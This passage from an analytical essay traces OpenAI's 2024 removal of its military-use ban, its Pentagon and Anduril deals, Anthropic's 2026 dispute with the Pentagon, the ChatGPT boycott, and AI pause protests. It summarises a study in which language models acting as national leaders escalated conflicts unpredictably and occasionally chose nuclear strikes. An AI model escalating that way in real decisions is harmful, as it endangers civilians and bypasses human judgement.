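The new wording was slightly stricter on weapons, but the move from risk to harm probably mattered more. A customer could break the old rule by working in a dangerous field, even if nobody got hurt. To show a breach of the new rule, somebody has to connect the use of a model to an injury, and most military work is several steps away from one. An officer might ask ChatGPT to plan fuel deliveries for a tank brigade or to summarise intercepted messages. Neither task is obviously "harm", although both help an army fight.

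Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, declined to tell The Intercept whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He did confirm that military customers, like everyone else, could not use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. If OpenAI applied that rule literally, the military could still use the technology for most support work, though not for most combat.

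### OpenAI's two explanations

Felix's first explanation was that OpenAI had wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply", because ordinary people all over the world now used its tools and could build their own versions of ChatGPT.

Within days the company gave Engadget a different reason. It said that some national security uses fitted its mission, and that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software. It said it had been unclear whether the old ban on military use allowed this work, so the new policy was meant to provide clarity "and the ability to have these discussions". On 16 January Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said at Davos that the old rule had been "essentially a blanket prohibition on military". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools*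 (2024) reports that she also said the company had held early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans.

Both explanations may be true, since OpenAI could have made the page clearer and opened up a market in the same edit. But readability doesn't explain why it removed this particular line, because "military and warfare" is three words long and easier to understand than what replaced it. The DARPA explanation is better, but OpenAI had already joined a Pentagon project while its ban was in force. In August 2023, DARPA named OpenAI as one of the companies helping with its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build software that finds and repairs security flaws. OpenAI either thought the ban did not apply to such work or had not worried much about the ban.

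There is a reasonable case for changing the ban, but it supports only an exception for defensive cybersecurity and medical care, which OpenAI could have written in one line. Instead, OpenAI removed the whole military-use ban, which left it free to take on work that nobody had yet described in public. In favour of the change, a complete ban applies equally to a letter from an army hospital and a plan for an airstrike. The DARPA contest was meant to protect software that civilian infrastructure also depends on, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping with it too. It is also hard to see whom the old ban protected if OpenAI would not promise to enforce it.

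### The critics

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that changing the policy's wording from "military and warfare" to "weapons" would let OpenAI support military operations as long as its software was not directly involved in developing weapons. She thought this distinction was disingenuous, because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it. Within a year OpenAI was working on systems for defending against drones, which is close to what she had described.

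Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, had written a paper with OpenAI researchers in 2022 that warned about military use. She said that OpenAI had moved from ruling out military activity to emphasising "flexibility and compliance with the law", which is a weak limit on armies because much of what they do is lawful. She slightly overstated the change on weapons, since OpenAI still banned developing them even where the law allowed it, but she was right about all other military activity.

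Khlaaf also argued that language models were too inaccurate and biased for war and would probably increase civilian casualties. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), whose appendix reprints OpenAI's old ban, provided some evidence on the models' judgement the same month. It tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In each simulation, eight copies of one model played the leaders of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, most of them even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

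Rivera and colleagues caution that the results depend on how they set up the game. In the game, no human could overrule the models, and OpenAI was not proposing to put GPT-4 in charge of a country. The experiment is a good reason to keep such models out of crisis decisions, but it has little bearing on using them to repair software or fill in forms.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to the timing, saying that OpenAI had removed the words while armed forces were using AI to choose targets in Gaza. She also found the new language vague and asked how the company would enforce it. Her point about Gaza concerned what a leading company was telling the world it would tolerate, whether or not anyone had used OpenAI's models there.

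### How much pressure OpenAI faced

In the best-documented protest, on 12 February 2024, PauseAI and Sam Kirchner's group No AGI gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco office as staff were leaving work. VentureBeat reported dozens of protesters. PauseAI (2024) had called on people to come and tell OpenAI to stop working with the Pentagon and to turn away all military customers.

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued that OpenAI repeatedly went back on its promises. Altman had boasted in June 2023 that the board could fire him, but when it did in November, he was back within days. Now OpenAI had changed its usage policy as well. She asked "what is the point of these policies" if they did not stop the company from doing whatever it wanted.

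Elmore's complaint was a good one, but the protest was a poor way to press it because the organisers also urged OpenAI's engineers to stop working on advanced AI altogether. The employees most likely to object to military contracts believed in the company's mission and thought that defence work betrayed it, so they could not join a protest against the mission itself.

OpenAI's employees had far more leverage than the crowd outside, and had used it three months earlier. When the board fired Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days. Employees did not protest the policy change on that scale. In January 2024 they also had no known weapons contract to object to, only a phrase deleted from the policy and some cybersecurity research. By contrast, Google's employees could point to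 drone footage when they opposed Project Maven.

Customers would have found it hard to influence OpenAI by leaving. The company reported about 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024. If 100,000 people had left over its military policy, new users would have replaced them in less than a day at the average growth rate for that period.

### The Microsoft route

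Even while the ban was in force, the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, according to WIRED's unnamed sources, cited in Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban*. Microsoft, a major defence contractor, had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its models.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) explains how such a gap can arise. Klyman examined the usage policies of 30 AI developers and found that cloud companies have their own rules, which differ from those of the developers whose models they sell. A developer can put its restrictions into its contract with a reseller, but these contracts are often private, so outsiders can't tell whether a public ban still applies to the reseller's customers. He also found little evidence that resellers had built the tools to enforce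 each developer's rules separately.

Restoring the three deleted words might therefore have achieved less than OpenAI's critics expected. OpenAI would also have had to hold Microsoft to the same rule to keep the models away from the military, and Microsoft would have lost business by agreeing.

The ban still had some effect. Klyman thinks companies usually comply with these policies because their lawyers worry about the risk of breaking them, and Makanju said many people had believed the ban prohibited useful projects. It at least discouraged direct sales, which OpenAI pursued next.

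### From translation to shooting down drones

By October 2024 OpenAI was seeking military customers. *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) described its sales effort and reported that Microsoft and Palantir, a data company with large defence contracts, were offering GPT-4 for classified work. A week later, on 24 October, the White House issued a memorandum on how the government should use AI for national security, and OpenAI (2024) published a statement on its own approach the same day.

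OpenAI argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that the technology could help them protect people, deter enemies and prevent wars. It suggested mild uses: scientific research, logistics, translation, summarising documents and reducing civilian harm. It said its policy and national security teams would review every proposed use against its rules and values such as safety and accountability.

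The strongest part of OpenAI's case is that democracies may become weaker if they refuse to use the best AI while their enemies adopt it. This supports supplying an army in general but gives little help in deciding which jobs to turn down. OpenAI left those decisions to its own employees, gave outsiders no part in the review, and did not promise to publish the results.

About six weeks later, OpenAI went beyond these mild examples. On 4 December it announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes military drones and surveillance systems. Somerville and Seetharaman (2024) reported in *OpenAI enters Silicon Valley's hot new biz* that Anduril would add OpenAI's technology to systems the US military uses against drones, but not to its other weapons.

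Whether this complied with the policy depends on what counts as a weapon. OpenAI had told its users not to "develop or use weapons" or "destroy property", and a system that shoots down drones destroys property. The company could reply that it was helping to protect soldiers from unmanned machines. That is a sensible moral distinction, and many people who dislike military AI would accept it. But the January policy doesn't make that distinction, so OpenAI was interpreting its own rule in its own favour.

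Within hours, some employees objected to the Anduril partnership on an internal forum. The Washington Post saw the messages and reported that staff wanted more openness from the company's leaders, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI*. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* reports that employees doubted OpenAI could limit the technology to drones and asked what would prevent its use against crewed aircraft. Management defended the deal, which went ahead.

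The employees had identified a real weakness in the limit. Software that helps an operator recognise and track one flying object can probably be adapted to track another, so the limit depended on a contract they could not read. But their forum posts did not threaten OpenAI as the staff revolt over Maven had threatened Google. Silicon Valley was also becoming more comfortable with Pentagon work, as Semafor had noted in January, and defending soldiers from drones was easier to accept than analysing footage for drone strikes.

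Before OpenAI offered ChatGPT through a Pentagon programme, it spent months weighing whether its employees would accept military use, according to Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*.

### The 2025 Pentagon contract

On 16 June 2025 the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. According to the notice, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025), OpenAI would build prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains". Seventeen months earlier, OpenAI's list of forbidden uses had included "warfare". OpenAI's own announcement of the contract gave gentler examples, such as health care for service members and defence against cyberattacks.

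The $200 million was the contract's maximum value, and the Pentagon committed $2 million at the start. The journalist Jack Poulson later pointed out that OpenAI had received more from a lesser-known $3.5 million contract to train US Cyber Command in using AI. Even the full $200 million, spent evenly over two years, would have added only about 1% to OpenAI's annual revenue, which was running at about $10 billion in June 2025.

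In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a $200 million ceiling. The Intercept had to sue for the records to find out what OpenAI had agreed to sell, and reported on them in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). According to passages reproduced by the AI Now Institute, the companies were also to help the Pentagon forecast the risks of future AI models, which they were building themselves. Khlaaf, by then the institute's chief scientist, doubted that they could do this well.

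A lawsuit did not establish what OpenAI had agreed to. One document that the Pentagon released, an expanded version of OpenAI's contract from early 2026, describes national security models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely decline a request. OpenAI says that this was a draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final contract does not contain it. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI's denial is specific and may well be accurate, but when the article appeared, neither the company nor the Pentagon had produced the final contract to prove it.

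### The rivals loosen their rules

When PauseAI protested in February 2024, it could still have pointed to companies with stricter rules on military use. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", as reprinted by Rivera and colleagues. Anthropic had no published exception for intelligence agencies, and Google still had its 2018 pledge not to build weapons.

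All three companies relaxed their limits within a year. In June 2024 Anthropic announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, though it kept its ban on designing or using weapons. In November it agreed to supply Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. Sherwood News' *OpenAI strikes deal with Anduril to bring its AI to the battlefield* describes that deal as part of a general rush towards military work. Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies and their contractors the same month, and Google dropped its pledge in February 2025. xAI had never offered much of a contrast, since its first openly released model, Grok-1, came with no usage policy, according to Klyman.

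These changes weakened OpenAI's critics. Angry customers could no longer punish OpenAI by moving to a large American rival that refused military work, and unhappy researchers could no longer leave for a job at one. In early 2024, while stricter rules still existed elsewhere, campaigners might have had a better chance of persuading Anthropic, Meta and Google to promise to keep them. Those companies would have been giving up business they did not yet have.

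### Why the critics had so little leverage

In law, a usage policy mostly binds the customer. OpenAI can close an account that breaks the rules, but people who merely relied on the rules generally can't make OpenAI keep them. Klyman concludes that "developers alone decide what constitutes acceptable use". OpenAI had never hidden this, and its 2023 policy warned users that the rules might change. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) has 14 entries since February 2021, and the one for 10 January 2024 still does not mention the military.

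OpenAI did not have to tell anyone outside the company about the change in advance. American regulators, by contrast, must usually publish proposed rule changes and take public comments, which gives opponents time to organise. OpenAI's critics learned of the deletion two days after it took effect. They then had to persuade the company to reverse its decision, which would have meant publicly admitting a mistake and perhaps turning away a partner it was already working with.

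Campaigners might have got further by asking OpenAI to announce changes to its military-use rules 60 days ahead and to publish each military use that it approved. Neither step would have required the company to give up a contract. Publishing approvals became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI again put national security on its list of restricted uses. Its *Usage policies* (2025) bar customers from using its services for national security or intelligence "without our review and approval". This rule is clearer than the 2024 wording and gives OpenAI a way to refuse harmful work, but the public has no way of knowing what the company has approved.

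OpenAI held firm because it mostly lacked the reason Google had to fear disruption costs. Money does not explain the difference, since the Pentagon's first commitment of $2 million was less than the $9 million Google had told its employees Maven was worth, and Google still gave Maven up. Where both costs are low, Luders expects a target to follow local custom, and in 2024 the custom among AI companies was moving quickly towards defence work.

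Refusing the Pentagon in June 2025 would probably have put more at risk than the $200 million contract, though, because the federal government also influences chip exports, data-centre permits and AI regulation. Five months earlier, Altman had stood beside President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

Campaigners who can't persuade a company often turn to the government, but that route was closed because the government was the customer. In an October 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration told national security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster, and the Trump administration signed the contracts. The EU's AI Act was no help either, because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

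## Early 2026: the Pentagon dispute and the boycott of ChatGPT

Anthropic began 2026 with closer ties to the Pentagon than its cautious reputation might suggest. Its 2025 contract made Claude the first frontier model allowed to run on the US government's classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Like OpenAI in January 2024, Anthropic had relaxed its rules to allow more defense work. But its contracts still barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks targets without a human decision.

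The Trump administration wanted to remove both limits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), told officials to put the words "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon were already tense. According to press reports that Anthropic later submitted to a court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding.

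### Anthropic refuses

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* reported that Hegseth threatened both to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that it is too useful to give up.

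Amodei refused on 26 February, though he did not object to military work or, in principle, to autonomous weapons. He wrote in *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* that such weapons could not yet match the judgement of trained troops and needed guardrails that did not exist. He had offered to help the department make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. As far as he knew, neither limit had slowed the armed forces' use of Claude.

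On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced on X that he would apply the label. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), Anthropic repeated that it supported every lawful national security use except those two. Hegseth made the formal decision on 3 March. On 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the later court opinion.

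The US military continued to use Claude in the meantime. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, and he said he did not know. Anthropic's two limits allowed many uses of Claude in warfare, including the kind of targeting work that had led Google employees to protest Project Maven.

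### OpenAI signs

Altman announced late on 27 February that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement reflected OpenAI's principles, which prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026).

OpenAI had been working on an expanded contract before Anthropic's deadline. The Intercept obtained a document, signed by both sides on 6 February, in which OpenAI agreed to a new version of its 2025 deal. Altman nevertheless called the final agreement "definitely rushed".

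In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026), OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. Its three red lines covered the two uses Anthropic had refused and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software, and employees with security clearance would help oversee them. The company also said it had asked the government to offer every developer the same terms and had opposed the label on Anthropic.

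Jeremy Lewin, a US official, said OpenAI and xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI wrote that it did not know why Anthropic could not reach this deal. Most of the public had not read either contract, but they could see that Anthropic had refused and that OpenAI, its largest rival, had signed within hours.

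### Pledges, uninstalls and lost revenue

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT, already existed. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that the campaign's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers after the news, by its operator's count, and that a Reddit post headed "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" received 30,000 upvotes. In June, QuitGPT said 700,000 people had pledged to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

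That total is the campaign's own count of pledges, which are easy to make. It doesn't show how many of the people who pledged had paid for ChatGPT, kept their promise or stayed away. Even if all of them had left, they would have been less than 0.25% of the 300 million weekly users OpenAI had already reported in December 2024.

The best early measurements come from Sensor Tower, which estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the company's figures up to 3 March. The table shows day-over-day changes in the United States.

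| Measure | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +51% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | −13% | +5% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | −5% | +8% |
| Uninstalls, Saturday 28 February | +295% | Not given |

Uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a day, almost quadrupling, and from 28 February to 3 March they averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store on Saturday 28 February, having ranked 124th a month earlier. On 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

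These figures don't measure how much OpenAI lost. Lee gives percentages without the number of uninstalls, and deleting an app does not by itself cancel a subscription. Part of the 13% fall in ChatGPT's users may reflect the weekend, when fewer people work or study. ChatGPT's daily US users were down only 2% from the previous week, and its worldwide daily users rose 3% on Monday 2 March.

Claude's rise to the top of the download chart also helped Anthropic much more than it hurt OpenAI, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If one in every 60 ChatGPT users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have doubled and ChatGPT's would have fallen by less than 2%.

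Axios found that some people leaving ChatGPT cited the contract as well as a $25 million donation by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to a political group supporting Trump. OpenAI could not have won all of them back by giving up military work.

### What the staff did

Employees at Google and OpenAI had started organising before OpenAI signed. In an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*, they asked their companies' leaders to stand with Anthropic and refuse to allow domestic mass surveillance or killing without human oversight. By 27 February more than 300 Google employees and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed the letter.

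The letter's signatories asked for something more achievable than the February 2024 protesters, who wanted OpenAI to turn away every military customer. An engineer who supported military work in general could sign this letter. It was also harder for OpenAI to dismiss, because the company said it shared the two red lines. The argument was therefore about whether its contract upheld them.

Still, signing did not commit anyone to leave, unlike the staff threat to quit that had brought Altman back in November 2023. The best-known resignation over the Pentagon deal was Caitlin Kalinowski's. She led OpenAI's robotics hardware work and resigned on 7 March, after OpenAI had already amended the contract. She accepted that AI had a role in national security, but thought surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation had needed more deliberation.

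On 9 March more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. This did OpenAI little harm, since its management also opposed the label.

### The agreement before and after 2 March

The wording OpenAI published on 28 February let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused to give that permission without its two exceptions. Most of the limits that followed in OpenAI's wording referred to existing law and policy. On 2 March OpenAI announced new language on surveillance. AFP's *OpenAI says to 'amend' Pentagon deal to ensure surveillance safeguards* (2026) reported that the change followed criticism that OpenAI was giving military officials too much power without oversight.

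| Subject | Published 28 February | Added 2 March | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance | Information gathered about Americans while watching somebody else |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | No deliberate tracking or monitoring with it | Analysis that the Pentagon doesn't consider tracking |
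| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Not excluded | The department affirmed that they would not use the service | OpenAI and the department could sign a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | No independent control where law or policy requires a human | No change | Weapons for which no rule requires one |
| Other lawful military work | Allowed | No change | Helping people choose targets, for example |

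The new language on purchased data was an improvement. Agencies can buy records of where people's phones have been, and US Senator Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth that the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. A promise to obey the law would not necessarily stop the department from searching that data with AI. Under the amended agreement, the department cannot use OpenAI's models on such data to deliberately track Americans.

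The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a loophole in the ban. An analyst could use the models to study messages sent by a foreign target and, in doing so, collect information about the Americans who replied. Warren asked the department whether its contracts allowed such incidental surveillance. The new clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and lawyers could disagree about whether that phrase limits the ban.

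The limits on weapons did not change. OpenAI's models may not independently direct an autonomous weapon where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's own policy, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without saying how much is appropriate. The clause therefore forbids much less than a reader of OpenAI's red line would expect.

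OpenAI gave two answers to this objection. One was that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the department could not loosen the limits later by changing those laws and policies. The published text only partly supports this, because it dates the directive but not the broader phrase about law, regulation and policy.

OpenAI also answered that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the device, while it was supplying models only through the cloud. Supplying them only this way is probably a better safeguard than the contract's wording, since OpenAI can enforce it by keeping control of the models. But a model in a distant data centre can still recommend targets, and it could send instructions to a drone that has a reliable connection.

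Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, thought the contract papers released later cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits. In an amendment dated 27 February, obtained by The Intercept, OpenAI agreed to place engineers with the military, including in combatant commands. OpenAI had presented its cleared staff as a safeguard. They might well notice misuse, but they would also help the military use the system. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section, so outsiders can't judge what power these employees have to stop misuse.

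It is strange that the Pentagon agreed to new surveillance limits with OpenAI within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on its own. The department may have agreed because the new terms forbade little that it planned to do. OpenAI said the department already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. Hegseth may also have cared most about making a contractor accept "all lawful purposes" before discussing exceptions. Control over guardrails is unlikely to have been the whole dispute, because Michael had complained that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails, yet OpenAI openly promised to run and update its own safety software.

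### What critics had that they lacked in January 2024

The amendment is the clearest concession OpenAI made on military work, and pressure probably caused it. On 28 February the company defended its contract as better protected than any before it, and by 2 March it had negotiated new language. OpenAI said the change made its principles as clear as possible. But it had apparently thought them clear enough two days earlier, and nothing else in the public record explains why it acted so quickly.

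| Source of leverage | January 2024 | February and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival with a different rule | Some rivals had stricter written policies that few customers knew about | Anthropic publicly refused the Pentagon and lost its business |
| Customers | Could switch, with no obvious place to go | Could move to Claude in minutes |
| Staff | No large protest | Hundreds signed a letter |
| News | OpenAI changed a web page, and reporters noticed two days later | A deadline, a refusal and OpenAI's deal, all within two days |

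The presence of a visible rival, Anthropic, made the largest difference because it made the other kinds of pressure easier to apply. Angry customers could switch to Anthropic, and staff could point to it as a company that had accepted a serious loss for the limits they wanted, and could imagine working there. People who had never read a usage policy could understand the story. Campaigners did not create this situation, since Anthropic made its decision during its own negotiations and Hegseth set the deadline that put that decision in the news.

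Switching to Claude was a poor way to protest military AI in general. Lee described Claude as having declined a partnership with the Pentagon, but Anthropic had been the Pentagon's partner for months and wanted to remain one.

OpenAI changed some wording but kept the contract, and Luders's two costs help explain why. Suppose all 700,000 people who pledged to cancel had been paying $20 a month and would return if OpenAI left the Pentagon. Refusing to leave would then cost OpenAI $168 million a year. The 2025 deal, which the February agreement expanded, was worth at most $100 million a year. OpenAI would have done better to give up the contract on these assumptions, which are very generous to the boycott.

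The government changed that calculation by punishing Anthropic, which said the restrictions would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. To use invented figures, if OpenAI saw a 10% risk that leaving would bring similar treatment and cost it $3 billion, the expected loss would be another $300 million. That would raise the cost of conceding to $400 million a year, far more than the boycott could plausibly have cost it. Adding two sentences about surveillance, which the Pentagon was willing to accept, cost OpenAI almost nothing.

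Anthropic's case also shows that a developer can survive refusing the Pentagon. In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fudan University. The funding doesn't mean that refusing was good for business, since investors may have cared far more about Anthropic's growth than about the Pentagon, but it gave any rival that had feared ruin some reason to fear it less.

### The contract, the boycott and the courts by December 2026

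The Pentagon's relationship with OpenAI grew. On 1 May the department announced agreements for classified work with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The agreements covered all "lawful operational use". In July, Warren asked whether the language in OpenAI's agreement was still the same as in February, and whether any company had received terms that the department had not offered Anthropic. She also cited reports that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations.

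In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It became available there for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Nothing suggests that the boycott caused the delay.

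OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its signed agreement contained all three red lines, but the full final text was still not public. The papers released for Google and xAI contained no oversight section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their agreements on classified networks, which may contain one.

QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, when *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) described it as youth-led and noted that OpenAI was considering selling shares to the public. QuitGPT also took part in street marches in San Francisco. A listing could eventually help boycotters, because OpenAI would have to publish regular accounts and bad news would affect its share price, but it might not reveal how many customers had left over the Pentagon dispute.

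In September the AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a much wider boycott. Marcus (2026) argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that the leading developers were knowingly doing something dangerous without public consent. His boycott included Anthropic, so people who joined could no longer switch from ChatGPT to Claude.

Anthropic had mixed results in court because the government had used two different laws against it. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the supply chain risk label under the narrower law. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the exclusion barred the military and its contractors from using the models.

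The main legal question in Washington was whether the 2018 law applies only if a company means harm. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use. The majority held that Anthropic did this by training limits into Claude, however noble its intentions. It accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion, since it appeared in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and that the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked.

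Henderson also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. This gives campaigners reason to worry too, because if they persuaded OpenAI to restore its old ban on military work, the government could cite the ruling in deciding how to respond, and other customers might leave as well. Lawyers at Blank Rome were already advising government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

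On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018.

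## 2026: larger marches and a conditional demand

Before 2026, protests about frontier AI had drawn a few dozen people at most. In February 2026 more than 300 marched in London, and in November about 1,000 did. Organisers in San Francisco also began demanding that each chief executive publicly promise that his company would stop developing frontier models if every other major developer did the same.

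| Date | Place and organiser | Demand | Turnout, and who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London: PauseAI's British branch, Pull the Plug and others | Chief executives should publicly back a pause | Over 300 (organisers) |
| 21 March | San Francisco: Stop the AI Race | A conditional pause | About 150 (a speaker) or 189 (organisers' event page) |
| 11 July | San Francisco: Stop the AI Race and allies | A conditional pause that includes China | Low hundreds (a marcher) |
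| 15 September | London: PauseAI's British branch | The government should halt the next generation of models | Not reported |
| 17 September | San Francisco: Stop the AI Race | The city should enforce a pause | About two dozen (local television) |
| 20 October | 50 US cities and campuses: Irreplaceable | A freeze, and federal regulation | About two dozen at OpenAI (local public broadcaster) |
| 21 November | London: PauseAI's British branch | A treaty and a British law | About 1,000 (press) |
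| 5 December | London: Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | State controls on AI and data centres | Hundreds (press) |

### How much the protests grew

Turnout in London is the most encouraging result for the campaigners. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a march on 28 February from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* gave about the same figure for the peak and cited Pull the Plug's count of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion after the march. On 21 November about 1,000 people marched from the BBC to Downing Street, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

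PauseAI's mock trial outside Google in June 2025 had drawn about 60 people. Turnout grew from 60 to 1,000 in under 17 months, doubling roughly every four months. That is faster than the seven-month doubling time the British branch had claimed in *One year of PauseAI UK*. The branch had hoped its next big march would be twice the size of February's, and it was more than three times as large.

This trend rests on very few data points, and the counts include people who were not marching for a pause. The branch says Pull the Plug supplied half of the February marchers. A commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* therefore put the number who wanted a pause at about 150, and saw no clear seven-month doubling in the earlier figures. Another marcher, commenting on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug had brought three people for every one from PauseAI,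 which would put PauseAI's share at only about 75. If either estimate is right, PauseAI's own following must have grown even faster by November.

News about AI probably did more than organising to produce the November crowd. In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might soon kill everyone, when newspapers were already full of stories about AI agents hacking companies. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to the British campaign within days. Joseph Miller, the branch's director, told him that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Very few of these people marched, since the November crowd was one-twentieth of their number even if "tens of thousands" means only 20,000.

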